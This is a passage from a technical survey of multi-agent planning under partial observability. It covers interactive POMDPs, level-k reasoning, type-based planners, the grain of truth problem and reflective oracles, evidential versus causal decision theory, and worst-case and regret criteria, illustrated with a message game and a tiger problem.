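| listen | 0.966 | 0.8 |
| open the right door | 0.025 | 0.1 |

Better predictions change what agent 1 does. With three steps left, an agent that treats agent 2 as noise opens a door immediately if it is at least 95.5% sure where the tiger is, because the tiger may soon move. The I-POMDP agent waits unless it is at least 97.1% sure. Waiting is less risky for it because it expects agent 2 to open a door at the first step with probability 0.09, compared with 0.2 under the noise model.

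Creaks also become useful. Suppose agent 1 is fairly sure that the tiger is on the left, but hears a creak while listening. Agent 2 has probably opened a door and made the tiger move, and will now need time to listen again. If agent 1 hears two growls in a row from the right, including the one that came with the creak, it opens the left door despite its initial belief.

The expected rewards in this comparison come from each agent's own model, so the I-POMDP agent's advantage is certain only if agent 2 is a level-0 agent with the assumed reward function and horizon. Agent 2's model of agent 1 is wrong either way, since it treats agent 1 as noise.

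### Agent 2's belief about the code

In the common version of the message game, suppose agent 2 considers two subintentional models of agent 1. With probability $w$, agent 1 uses $x$ to mean $L$ and $y$ to mean $R$, and with probability $1-w$ it uses the reverse code. There are four interactive states, one for each combination of state and code. The message $x$ rules out two of them, leaving $L$ with the first code and $R$ with the reverse code. As before, agent 2 should rely on a code only if it is at least 70% confident in it. It therefore guesses $L$ after $x$ only if $w$ is at least 0.7, guesses $L$ after $y$ only if $w$ is at most 0.3, and otherwise always guesses $R$. Its highest expected reward is

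$$U(w)=\max\{w,\;0.7,\;1-w\}$$

Like the value function in the tiger problem, this function consists of three straight lines and is lowest in the middle. It also gives the value of learning the code in advance. At $w=0.5$, knowing the code would raise agent 2's expected reward from 0.7 to 1.

Agent 2 now has a definite objective for every $w$, but the game doesn't determine $w$. It also doesn't determine the probability agent 1 should assign to agent 2 reading $x$ as $L$. Suppose agent 1 assigns probability 0.9 to this reading and 0.1 to the reverse, while agent 2 has $w=0.1$. Agent 1 then uses $x$ for $L$, and agent 2 reads $x$ as $R$. Each maximises its expected reward given its beliefs and expects to get 0.9, but every guess is wrong and both get 0.

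Intentional models don't determine $w$ either. A level-0 agent 1 treats agent 2's guess as noise, so it has no reason to prefer one message over the other. Under Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's rule for ties, a level-1 agent 2 expects random messages and always guesses $R$. A level-2 agent 1 foresees this and is indifferent between the messages too. The agents get 0.7 at every level. To do better, agent 2 needs a prior that already favours one code, perhaps from experience with similar senders.

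### How deep to reason

The choice of level can matter as much as the choice of prior. In the simplest scheme, level-$k$ reasoning, each agent best-responds to an opponent exactly one level below it. In the opposed version of the message game, the agents' reasoning about each other goes in a circle, and an agent's level determines where it stops. If agent 1 uses one of the codes at level 0, agent 2 is always right when it is one level above agent 1 and always wrong when it is one level below. If agent 2 ignores the message, it is right 70% of the time, whatever agent 1's level.

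Deeper reasoning can also hurt when agents cooperate. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language-model agents choose repeatedly between two options. Both agents got 5 points whenever their choices differed. When each agent could see only its partner's previous choice, pairs one reasoning level apart always scored the maximum of 75 points, while pairs at the same level or two levels apart scored 0. For instance, two level-1 agents each expect the other not to adapt, so both adapt in the same way and their choices match again.

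To avoid fixing the partner's level in advance, Mu and colleagues built an agent that models partners at levels 0, 1 and 2 and responds to whichever model best predicts the real partner's choices. However, the agent can recognise only those three levels.

An opponent outside the agent's list of models can exploit the agent. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) argues that an agent can't draw correct conclusions about an opponent that reasons more deeply, but can still notice that the opponent's behaviour fits none of its models. When the paper's agents detect such an anomaly, they stop trusting their beliefs and switch to a defensive policy, which may mean giving up reward by leaving the game.

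The threat of this switch can deter an opponent. Alon and colleagues tried the method in two repeated games. The first was a bargaining game, where one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. In the second, the players had opposed rewards and only one knew the payoffs. In both games, the method reduced exploitation of the less sophisticated agents. A deeper opponent can try to avoid triggering the alarm, but this limits how much it can exploit the other agent.

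### Cheaper models

Much of the later work replaces nested beliefs with something easier to compute. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) keeps the levels but assumes that the other agent plans as though everyone could see the state. Predicting its actions then takes time proportional to the horizon and to the number of levels, and the whole problem can be solved in polynomial time. The assumption works well if the other agent has accurate sensors. It would fail in the message game, because agent 1 would think that agent 2 could see the state and so would have no reason to send an informative message.

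Type-based methods don't use levels. The planner starts with a list of complete policies, called types, that the other agents may be using, and a prior probability for each. Its belief covers the physical state, the others' types and their histories. This turns the POSG into a POMDP for the planning agent (Schwartz, Kurniawati and Hutter, 2023, *Combining a Meta-Policy and Monte-Carlo Planning for Scalable Type-Based Reasoning*). The planner tracks the others' histories because their next actions depend on them, but it doesn't need to track the others' beliefs.

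Their planner chooses an action by simulating many possible continuations from its current belief. To avoid wasting time on poor actions, it first has the listed policies play against each other and records how well each does. During the search, it favours the actions of policies that did well against the types that are likely under its current belief. With enough simulations, its choices approach those of the Bayes-optimal policy, which maximises expected reward for the given list and prior. Schwartz and colleagues ran it on problems with up to four agents and about $10^{14}$ states.

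Larger problems require cruder shortcuts. Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System*, show that hidden types create a POMDP even if everyone sees the physical state, and that exact solutions are feasible only for tiny examples. One shortcut first computes, for each type $m$, the expected reward $Q_m(s,a_i)$ of taking action $a_i$ and then playing optimally against that type. The agent then chooses

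$$a_i\in\arg\max_{a}\sum_m b(m)\,Q_m(s,a)$$

This assumes the agent will know the type from the next step on, so it gives an action no extra value for helping to reveal the type. Zhu and Lin compared 13 planners on a route-planning problem with up to 50 agents. A group of simple planners, which they call safe agents, did well in most cases. All the planners assume that the other agents respond only to the current state and don't learn during play.

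Responding only to the most likely type can fail. In the message game with $w=0.6$, agent 2 would then rely on the first code, although it would do better to ignore the message.

*Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* found a similar effect in a chase on a 25 by 25 grid with obstacles. Two pursuers had nine policies to choose from, each trained against an evader at a different level. One program estimated the evader's level at every step and used the matching policy. Another learned by trial and error to choose among the same nine policies to maximise reward alone. It got 11.2% more reward than the best version of the level-estimating program, although it often chose a policy that didn't match the evader's true level.

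Part of the explanation is that each policy had learned to play from the start of a chase, so the matching policy might no longer be the best one to use after other policies had led the pursuers somewhere unfamiliar. In a further test, the researchers revealed the evader's true level partway through and switched to the matching policy. The later they switched, the lower the reward, and after a long enough delay it was lower than the reward-trained program's.

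### When the list or the prior is wrong

A Bayes-optimal policy is optimal only for the list of types and the prior given to the planner. In *POSGGym*, Schwartz, Newbury and colleagues measured how much this matters in five games, some cooperative and some competitive. For each game, they prepared two groups of five or six policies. They gave a planner one group as its list of types, then tested it with agents from either the same group or the other one.

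When the list was right, the planners' average reward rose steadily as search time increased from 0.1 to 20 seconds per move. When the list was wrong, extra time helped little and sometimes reduced the reward, because the planners were optimising more thoroughly against the wrong opponents. Policies trained in advance against the same lists also did worse with unfamiliar agents than with familiar ones, but they coped better with unfamiliar agents than the planners did. The size of the loss depends on the test groups, and a larger or more varied list might reduce it.

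One could try to include every possible model in the prior. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi considered basing the prior on Kolmogorov complexity, which would give more weight to models with shorter descriptions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of idealised agents whose prior covers all computable universes and also favours simple ones. The agents predict their own actions too, so they treat themselves as part of the world that they and others are trying to predict.

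Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents can predict one another consistently without cutting off the regress at any finite level. The regress therefore does not make mutual prediction impossible in principle, but the construction relies on idealised oracles that no ordinary computer can implement exactly. A preference for simplicity would also do little to determine $w$ in the message game, because the two codes differ only in which message stands for which state, so their descriptions are about equally long.

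## Whether agents can hold accurate beliefs about each other

An agent that plays the same opponents repeatedly can correct a bad prior by watching what they do. But the opponents are learning too, which may change how they act. Each agent is then trying to predict opponents who respond to its own behaviour. It isn't obvious that all the agents' beliefs can be accurate at once, or how the agents will act if they are.

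### Learning to predict one another

In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that mutual prediction is possible under certain conditions. Meulemans and colleagues, who build on the theorem, give its premises:

- The agents repeat a one-step game forever, and after every round they all see everyone's actions.
- Each agent knows its own reward function. It doesn't need to know anyone else's.
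- Each agent has a prior over the others' policies, which it treats as independent of one another. It updates by Bayes' rule and always plays a best response to its current beliefs.
- Each agent's prior has a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the policies the others really use.

Play therefore approaches a Nash equilibrium. For any $\varepsilon>0$ there is a time after which, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, the rest of the game looks almost exactly like play in which no agent could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing its policy. The agents don't assume that anyone is rational or in equilibrium. They can start from the kind of subjective probabilities that Kadane and Larkey recommended and still come close to the equilibrium behaviour that Harsanyi expected.

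A grain of truth is enough for learning because it limits an agent's total prediction error. If the prior gives the true policies probability $w$, the agent's forecasts give every course of play at least $w$ times its true probability. The agent's prediction errors over the whole infinite game therefore add up to at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits on average. An agent that gives even odds to a move that is certain makes an error of one bit. With $w=1/1000$, the limit is just under 10 bits, or about ten such errors. Since the total is finite, the errors must eventually become negligible.

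At that point the agents are close to what Kalai and Lehrer call a subjective equilibrium. Each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, and those beliefs give the right probabilities for everything the agent will observe. The beliefs may still be wrong about what would happen after actions that nobody takes.

For example, in the common version of the message game, suppose agent 1 always sends $x$. Agent 2 guesses $R$ after $x$ and would guess $L$ after $y$, but agent 1 wrongly believes that agent 2 would guess $R$ after either message. Both get 0.7, and nothing they see contradicts their beliefs. These policies are not a Nash equilibrium, because agent 1 could get 1 by sending $y$ in state $L$. But the same play occurs in a Nash equilibrium where agent 2 really would guess $R$ after either message. Kalai and Lehrer showed that in the repeated games they studied, one can always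 find a Nash equilibrium with the same play, which is how they get from subjective equilibrium to Nash equilibrium.

### Why a hidden state weakens the result

For games like POSGs, where agents don't all see the same things, Kalai and Lehrer reached a weaker conclusion in 1995, that Bayesian agents with a grain of truth approach a subjective version of correlated equilibrium. As Meulemans and colleagues explain, each agent's later behaviour depends on its private history, and these histories are correlated because they come from the same game, so they work like private messages from a mediator.

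The substitution argument also fails when agents have to learn their own reward functions. It assumed that agents know these functions, so that false beliefs about untried actions could only concern other agents' replies. Suppose agent 2 in the message game always guesses $L$ because it believes that guessing $R$ earns nothing. It gets 0.3 on average, as it expects. Because it never tries $R$, it never learns that $R$ would earn 0.7. Its policy is part of a subjective equilibrium even though it is strictly dominated, and no Nash equilibrium produces the same play.

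Meulemans and colleagues prove that in any game, every combination of deterministic policies is a subjective equilibrium under some set of beliefs. Subjective equilibrium therefore excludes no deterministic policy in POSGs unless something else restricts the agents' beliefs.

A similar theorem covers agents that plan with interactive POMDPs. If their initial beliefs meet a truth-compatibility condition, they come within $\varepsilon$ of a subjective equilibrium in finite time and reach one in the limit. But it has proved hard to construct initial beliefs that are both natural and truth-compatible, and so hard to demonstrate the process on a computer. Part of the difficulty is that these models have finite levels, so when two such agents meet, at least one has left out the other's true model. Its prior then contains a grain of truth only if some shallower model happens to behave the same way.

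### Matching pennies

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem assumes that every agent has a grain of truth. Matching pennies shows why this assumption is hard to satisfy. In this game, two agents each show heads or tails. Agent 1 gets 1 if the coins match, agent 2 gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0.

Suppose each agent thinks that the other either always shows heads or always shows tails, with equal probability. In the first round, agent 1 shows heads and agent 2 shows tails. Agent 1 is now certain that agent 2 will keep showing tails, so it switches to tails to match it. Agent 2 is certain that agent 1 will keep showing heads, so it stays with tails to avoid a match. In the second round, both show tails. Agent 2 had given this outcome probability zero, so Bayes' rule does not determine what it should believe next.

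One could add agent 1's real policy to agent 2's list. This policy shows heads, then copies agent 2's first move forever. If agent 2 gives it enough weight, agent 2's best response is to show tails once and heads from then on. That response isn't on agent 1's list, and adding it may change agent 1's best response, which then has to go on agent 2's list, and so on. Escaping this loop requires a class of policies that contains the best responses to beliefs over the class itself. Finding a large class of this kind is called the grain of truth problem.

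No class of deterministic policies can solve this problem for matching pennies. If each agent's policy were deterministic and on the other's list, each would eventually predict the other's next move almost with certainty. Agent 1 would then match the move it predicted and agent 2 would avoid the move it predicted, but they can't both succeed, so the agents have to randomise. Yet a Bayesian agent is at best indifferent to randomising, because some deterministic policy is always among its best responses.

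Small classes do work in some other games. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each policy in the class cooperates until some fixed round, or forever, but defects permanently once the opponent defects. After any defection, an agent that believes its opponent's policy is in this class expects defection from then on, so it defects too. Before that, it only has to decide when to stop cooperating. Its best response is therefore another policy in the class, whatever its prior. Two such agents either cooperate forever or both defect from some round on.

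The example no longer works if the class also includes tit for tat, the policy that starts by cooperating and then repeats the opponent's last move. After a defection, it can then make sense to cooperate once more in case the opponent is forgiving, but no policy in the class does that.

### Two impossibility results

Other theorists showed that such failures are hard to avoid. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) sets out two of these results. The one by John Nachbar, from 1997 and 2005, concerns infinitely repeated games that meet two conditions. The first is that no agent has a weakly dominant action, meaning one that is never worse than another action. The second is that an agent is guaranteed less when the opponent can foresee its action than when it can foresee the opponent's. Matching pennies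 qualifies, since the two guaranteed amounts are 0 and 1. The prisoner's dilemma fails the first condition because defection is dominant, so the small class above is not a counterexample.

For games that qualify, Nachbar proved that no class of policies can have all of the following properties:

- Learnability: each agent learns to predict the other's actions.
- Caution and symmetry: the class stays the same under simple changes to its policies, such as swapping the names of the actions.
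- Purity: every policy that randomises has a deterministic counterpart in the class, which only ever chooses actions that the randomising policy chooses with more than some fixed probability.
- Consistency: each agent always has a nearly best response within the class.

Roughly, purity gives agent 1 a deterministic version of its best response, and symmetry gives agent 2 a policy that foils this version at every step. Agent 1 should be able to learn that policy. But if agent 1 could predict agent 2's moves and respond well to them, agent 2 wouldn't be foiling it.

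Dean Foster and Peyton Young's 2001 result assumes that nature adds a small random number, drawn from a continuous distribution, to the rewards, and it needs no conditions on the class. In games like matching pennies, the agents then almost surely neither learn to predict each other nor approach a Nash equilibrium. Suppose agent 1 gets 1.01 for matching on heads and 1 for matching on tails. In a single round, it is indifferent only if it believes agent 2 will show heads with probability exactly $1/2.01$. If its belief differs even in the tenth decimal place, it has a strictly best move and plays it. Because the distribution is continuous, an exact tie has probability zero, so the agents don't randomise, and deterministic agents can't both predict each other and respond rationally.

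### Reflective oracles

According to Wyeth and colleagues, the first rich class with a grain of truth came 22 years after Kalai and Lehrer's paper. Two agents can't predict each other by simulating each other's programs, because the simulations would never finish. The solution replaces simulation with an oracle, an imaginary device from computability theory that a program can query for answers it may be unable to compute.

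A reflective oracle answers queries about programs that may themselves use the oracle. A query consists of a program $T$, an input and a number $p$. The oracle must return 1 if the probability that $T$ outputs 1 on that input is greater than $p$, and 0 if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

The last rule prevents paradoxes. Leike and colleagues consider a program that asks the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the oracle returns 1 (yes) and 1 if it returns 0 (no). Either answer, given with certainty, would be false. But if the oracle returns 1 half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and the rule allows the oracle to answer at random in that case.

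Matching pennies has the same structure. Suppose two agents know each other's programs and each uses the oracle to find out which side of the coin has the higher expected reward. If the oracle always answered heads for agent 1, it would have to answer tails for agent 2, but then the correct answer for agent 1 would be tails. The oracle's answers are consistent only if they are random, with heads and tails equally likely for each agent. The agents reach the Nash equilibrium without having to decide to randomise, because the randomness comes from the oracle.

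The solution to the grain of truth problem uses the class of all policies that a randomising program can compute with access to a given reflective oracle. This class contains every policy that an ordinary computer could run. Wyeth and colleagues show that it also contains the best responses to beliefs over its own policies.

All the programs can be listed in an infinite sequence, so an agent can assign each one a positive prior probability. A program with access to the oracle can compute forecasts that weight every policy in the class appropriately. This makes an agent's predictions about the others computable with the oracle too.

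Next comes the response. Let $V(a)$ and $V(b)$ be the expected rewards of two actions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An ordinary program can calculate them more and more precisely, but if they are equal it may never find out, and so never choose. With the oracle, the agent constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\big[1+V(a)-V(b)\big]$$

and queries whether this is greater than one half. The answer picks out the better action if there is one and an arbitrary action if there is a tie. The resulting policy belongs to the class.

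This is consistent with both impossibility results, because the class violates a premise of each. It fails Nachbar's purity condition because it contains randomising policies with no deterministic counterpart in the class. Foster and Young's random rewards can be any real numbers, whereas the oracle construction covers only computable games, of which there are countably many. The oracle also has some freedom in completing the forecasts of programs that never halt, which can make two actions' expected rewards exactly equal.

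No computer can implement a reflective oracle exactly. But Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, which means that a program can produce an endless series of guesses for each answer that converges to the right one. The user can stop the program at any time and take the current guess, but doesn't know how close it is. With an ordinary approximation, the user can ask for three correct decimal places and know when the program has found them.

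### Known and unknown games

The 2016 paper focused on agents that must learn the game as well as each other's policies. If these agents are Bayesian, they may never learn to act well, even with a grain of truth. They may avoid an action that looks bad and so never discover that it is good, like agent 2 when it believes that guessing $R$ is useless. The problem is worst when a single mistake could cause a permanent loss, because exploring then looks too dangerous.

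Leike and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling. The agent draws a hypothesis about its whole environment, including other agents, at random from its current beliefs. It follows the optimal policy for that hypothesis for a while, then draws again. If agent 2 gave even a small probability to the true rewards, it would eventually draw a hypothesis under which $R$ is a good guess, try $R$, and learn from the result.

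If all agents do this with the oracle's class, the probability that a given agent's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of a best response approaches 1, for every $\varepsilon>0$. The theorem holds in any computable game, including games with a hidden state and private observations, so it applies to POSGs, where Kalai and Lehrer's Bayesian agents had no such guarantee. The agents don't need to know at the start that other agents exist. They give up reward while they explore, and the theorem sets no limit on how long that takes. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a good equilibrium. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that two Thompson samplers need not end up cooperating in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, since permanent defection is also an equilibrium. The outcome depends on their priors and on chance.

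Wyeth and colleagues later returned to Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, in which Bayesian agents know the game, repeat it forever and see all actions. The 2016 paper suggested that reflective oracles would meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, but it neither constructed the required class of policies nor gave a proof. It also stated that the players must know that the others are Bayesian, which is unnecessary. Wyeth and colleagues constructed the class, gave the proof, and extended the construction from two symbols to larger sets of actions and observations. In matching pennies, Bayesian agents that care little about the future come to show heads about half the time.

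### The shared oracle

All these results assume that the agents use the same reflective oracle, but there are many. In the common version of the message game, suppose the agents know each other's programs and use an oracle to determine their best responses. One oracle may give answers under which $x$ means $L$, and another may give answers under which $x$ means $R$, with both sets of answers consistent. Two agents with the same oracle agree on a code from the start, but if their oracles differ, each may correctly work out a best response to a partner that shares its oracle, which its actual partner does not.

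A shared oracle thus contains a choice of equilibrium for every game the agents might play. Rational agents who have not settled on such a choice still need a way to reach one. Bounded approximations would probably not help, because they are likely to differ as much as the oracles do. A more realistic theory might have to describe something like negotiation. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming a shared oracle, but suggest that the assumption may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

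Alternatively, an agent could use incomplete models, which place some constraints on what will happen without predicting everything. For instance, a model might specify that the second of two coin tosses will be the opposite of the first, without giving a probability for the first. To act on such a model, the agent can minimise its maximum regret, which is the most reward it could lose by not knowing the true probabilities.

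In the message game, suppose agent 2 knows that agent 1 uses one of the two codes but doesn't know how likely each is. If it relies on one code, its regret can be as high as 1. If it always guesses $R$, its regret is at most 0.3, so it should always guess $R$. An agent of this kind might notice regularities in the behaviour of an opponent too complex for it to simulate. But the idea was proposed as a research programme, without a proof that such agents approach an equilibrium.

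Meulemans and colleagues replace the oracle with the reflective universal inductor, a predictor that can consistently forecast worlds in which other agents use the same predictor. The agents still have to share this predictor.

### When an agent's own action is evidence

So far, an agent's choice has given it no evidence about what the others are choosing at the same moment. Meulemans and colleagues drop this assumption. Their agents also predict their own actions, and have beliefs about whole universes that include themselves. If an agent gives extra weight to universes in which the agents resemble each other, its own action becomes evidence about the others' actions.

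The standard example is the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let $c$ be the probability that the twin cooperates given that the agent cooperates, and $d$ the probability that the twin cooperates given that the agent defects. The expected rewards are

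$$\text{cooperate: }2c\qquad\qquad\text{defect: }3d+(1-d)=1+2d$$

so cooperation is better whenever $c-d>\tfrac12$. With an exact copy, $c=1$ and $d=0$, and cooperation earns 2 against 1.

This calculation follows evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what one should expect on learning that one has taken it. Causal decision theory considers only what the action brings about. The twin chooses separately, so the agent's choice has no effect on it, and the causal theorist uses the same probability in both cases. With $c=d$, defection is better by exactly 1 whatever the twin is likely to do. The two theories agree on the rewards and the agents' policies, but they disagree about which probabilities belong in the definition of a best response:

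$$\text{causal: }\sum_{a_{-i}}\Pr(a_{-i}\mid h_i)\,R_i(a_i,a_{-i})\qquad\text{evidential: }\sum_{a_{-i}}\Pr(a_{-i}\mid h_i,a_i)\,R_i(a_i,a_{-i})$$

The definition of Nash equilibrium takes the causal side, because it holds the other agents' policies fixed while one agent considers a change.

Meulemans and colleagues define two equilibria for evidential agents. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is an evidential best response to its beliefs, and those beliefs match what happens. Twins who always cooperate also need beliefs about defection, which never happens. These beliefs come from small deviations, much as in a sequential equilibrium, but the twins' deviations may be correlated. If both cooperate with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and both defect with probability $\varepsilon$, then defection by one implies defection by the other, however small $\varepsilon$ is. With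 these beliefs, mutual cooperation is a subjective embedded equilibrium.

In an embedded equilibrium, agents' beliefs about deviations come from a dependency distribution known to all of them. It gives the probabilities of what the others would do if an agent took an action that its policy never takes. It might reflect, for example, that a designer gave all the agents the same parameters. If the distribution leaves the others' policies unchanged, every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium. If it has the twins act alike, mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium and mutual defection no longer is, since a twin that considered cooperating would expect the other to cooperate too. The POSG's tuple doesn't include a dependency distribution, so it doesn't determine which of these outcomes are embedded equilibria.

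Agents can also learn that they are alike. Meulemans and colleagues consider two identical agents that repeat the prisoner's dilemma and care only about the current round. Each starts with some probability that the other is a copy, and otherwise treats the other's policy as an independent draw from the same prior. The difference $c-d$ then equals the current probability that the other is a copy, so an agent cooperates once this exceeds one half. Suppose this probability starts at 0.2, 10% of the policies in the prior always defect, and each round of mutual defection rules out half of the remaining policies that don't always defect. After one, two and three such rounds, the probability rises to 0.31, 0.43 and 0.54. The agents therefore defect three times and cooperate from the fourth round on. If they had started below 1/11, they would have defected forever.

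More generally, in repeated games, these agents approach a subjective embedded equilibrium if they have a grain of truth and do not rule out any course of play. If they all have the same beliefs, their play also approaches that of an embedded equilibrium. With private observations, they have the same problem with untested beliefs as other Bayesian agents.

### The causal reply

A causal theorist can accept this mathematics and still reject the advice. An agent that cooperates gets 1 less than it would have got by defecting, whatever the twin does. Its cooperation is evidence that the twin cooperates, but doesn't cause the twin to do so. If evidential twins get higher payoffs, that is because each had a cooperative partner, and each could have got 3 by defecting. The causal theorist can also agree that someone who programs both agents should make them cooperate, because that choice determines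 both actions, but would say that the example confuses this designer's problem with the one each agent faces.

Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for building on evidential decision theory. It opens up new ways to cooperate, and it fits current AI models, which predict actions and observations from what came before and don't easily represent interventions. A causal theorist could grant both points, since neither shows that the evidential calculation is correct. Meulemans and colleagues also argue that a preference for simple hypotheses favours universes with similar agents, because a description of such a universe needs to include the agents' shared program only once. This supports the belief that the other agent is a copy, but the causal theorist doesn't dispute that belief in the twin case.

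The message game illustrates the causal theorist's worry. Suppose both agents come from the same production batch. Half of all batches use $x$ for $L$, the other half use the reverse code, and agent 2 can't inspect its own program. After receiving $x$, a causal agent 2 gives $L$ a probability of 0.3 and guesses $R$. An evidential agent 2 reasons that guessing $L$ would be a sign that its batch uses $x$ for $L$, in which case the state is certainly $L$, while guessing $R$ would be a sign that its batch uses the reverse code, in which case the state is certainly $R$. It therefore expects to be right whichever it guesses, although nature fixed the state before agent 1 sent the message.

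If agent 2 then breaks the tie by guessing $R$ after every message, it is right only 70% of the time. It wrongly assumed that its guess would follow its batch's code, when in fact the guess came from fresh deliberation. An evidential theorist can fairly answer that these beliefs were false and that an embedded equilibrium rules them out. Repeated play would also expose them. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, however, the agents are copies, and their choices to cooperate really are correlated. Causal and evidential theorists would predict the same frequencies there, so experience cannot settle which of them defines a best response correctly.

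## Guaranteed value and long-run average reward

An agent that doesn't trust its beliefs about the others can choose a policy by its worst case instead. Its guaranteed reward, or maxmin reward, is

$$\underline v_i=\max_{\pi_i}\;\min_{\pi_{-i}}\;J_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})$$

For each of its policies, the agent finds the lowest expected reward the other agents could leave it with, then picks the policy where this minimum is highest. It needs no prior over policies and no reward function other than its own, but it must know the transition and observation probabilities and the starting distribution.

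### What an agent can secure

In the message game, if agent 2 relies on a code and agent 1 uses the reverse one, agent 2 is always wrong, so decoding guarantees nothing. Always guessing $R$ guarantees 0.7. No policy, even a randomised one, guarantees more, because agent 1 can send $x$ in both states, and agent 2 is then right at most 70% of the time. Agent 2's rewards are the same in all three versions, so its guarantee is 0.7 in each. Agent 1's guarantee is 0.3 in the common version, −0.7 in the opposed version and 0 in the mixed version.

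In the opposed version, the two guarantees add up to zero. Agent 2 can guarantee itself 0.7, and agent 1 can prevent it from getting more, so 0.7 is the value of the game in Shapley's sense. If the agents may randomise, every finite-horizon POSG between two agents with opposed rewards has a Nash equilibrium and therefore a value.

The guarantee is a compelling objective here because agent 1 wants the outcome that is worst for agent 2. Agent 2 can expect more than 0.7 only if agent 1 makes a mistake. Agent 2 also doesn't need to hide its strategy, because agent 1 gains nothing by learning that agent 2 always guesses $R$.

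In the common version, the same policy earns 0.3 less than a code, which would earn both agents 1. Agent 2 would be protecting itself against a partner that misleads it even though this lowers the partner's own reward. Agent 1's guarantee is only 0.3 because agent 2 might always guess $L$, an even stranger worst case because that policy is strictly dominated for agent 2. Guarantees are still useful as lower limits when rewards differ, because every Nash equilibrium gives each agent at least its guaranteed reward. Otherwise, the agent could gain by switching to its maxmin policy.

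With three or more agents, the reward an agent can guarantee itself may be less than the lowest reward the others can hold it to. Suppose agents 2 and 3 each show heads or tails, and agent 1 names a side. Agent 1 gets 1 if the coins differ or if it names the side that both show, and otherwise 0. It can guarantee itself 0.5 on average by naming a side at random. Agents 2 and 3 could hold it to 0.5 if they could toss a coin in secret and both show the result. If they have to randomise separately, their coins often differ, and they can only hold agent 1 to 0.75. Whether this game has a value therefore depends on whether agents 2 and 3 share a source of randomness that agent 1 can't see.

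### Regret

An agent that plays the same game many times can aim higher than its guarantee without forming a prior. Its average regret after $N$ rounds is the amount per round that it would have gained by using the best single policy throughout:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_i(N)=\max_{\pi_i'}\;\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\Big[J_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}^t)-J_i(\pi_i^t,\pi_{-i}^t)\Big]$$

Here $\pi^t$ is the agents' policies in round $t$. In finite games, some learning rules push an agent's average regret towards zero whatever the others do. An agent using such a rule eventually averages at least its guaranteed reward, because its maxmin policy is one of the policies that regret compares it with. It can also earn much more. If agent 1 in the common message game uses the same code in every round, an agent 2 with low regret eventually decodes the messages and earns close to 1.

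Morrill, Greenwald and Bowling (2021), in *The Partially Observable History Process*, recommend regret as the standard for an agent that knows nothing about others' motives. Their model combines everything outside the agent's control into one "daimon", which may be an adversary, a teammate, a teacher or pure chance. They argue that using an equilibrium concept would mean assuming the daimon has incentives and a degree of rationality, which it may not have. Using regret requires neither assumption, but it requires repetition. A single long run of a POSG may never return to the same history, so they apply the standard only to processes that end and start again.

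Regret is harder to interpret when the others react to what the agent does. The formula compares policies against $\pi_{-i}^t$, the policies the others actually used, although the others might have acted differently if the agent had. In 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against tit for tat, with the same rewards as in the twins' game, an agent that always defects earns 3 once and then 1 per round, or 102 in total. An agent that always cooperates earns 2 per round, or 200 in total. Yet the defector has no regret, because always cooperating against an opponent that defected 99 times would have earned only 2. The cooperator has a regret of 1 per round, because its opponent cooperated every time and always defecting would have earned 300.

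If the whole 100-round match counted as a single round, tit for tat would be a fixed policy, and an agent that played many matches would learn to cooperate until near the end. But the same problem would then arise between matches, because the agent needs many of them and its opponent must not carry anything over from one to the next. Against an opponent that holds a permanent grudge over the first move, the agent never gets a second chance to find out what the other move would have led to.

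### When nature chooses the probabilities

Worst-case reasoning also applies to an agent that is alone but unsure of its model. A robust POMDP specifies a set of possible transition probabilities, such as all those between 0.1 and 0.9, and the agent wants a policy that does well under the worst of them. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues show in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* that this problem is a POSG with opposed rewards. The second agent is an imaginary opponent called nature, which picks the probabilities to minimise the agent's reward. Descriptions of robust POMDPs often don't specify when nature chooses or what it knows at that point, and these details affect the answer.

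One of their examples has a single visible state and two actions. Action $a$ gives a reward of 300 with probability $p$, and action $b$ gives 300 with probability $1-p$, where $p$ lies between 0.1 and 0.9. If nature sees the action before it sets $p$, it picks 0.1 after $a$ and 0.9 after $b$. The agent then expects 30 whatever it does, so all its policies are equally good. If nature has to set $p$ first, choosing by a fair coin toss gives the agent 150 on average for every $p$, and no other policy guarantees as much. Always choosing $a$ is therefore optimal in the first case, but in the second it guarantees an average of only 30.

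The other detail is whether nature may change the uncertain probabilities over time. Bovy and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone. A dented blade causes a drift whose probability is unknown but fixed, while wind causes a drift that can vary from one step to the next. A city still trying out positions for its drone detectors can vary the probability of detection at first, but must eventually settle on one. If the agent can see the state and each uncertain probability belongs to one state and action, it makes no difference whether nature chooses once or repeatedly. The agent doesn't need memory here, so nature has no reason to change a choice that was already the worst possible for the agent.

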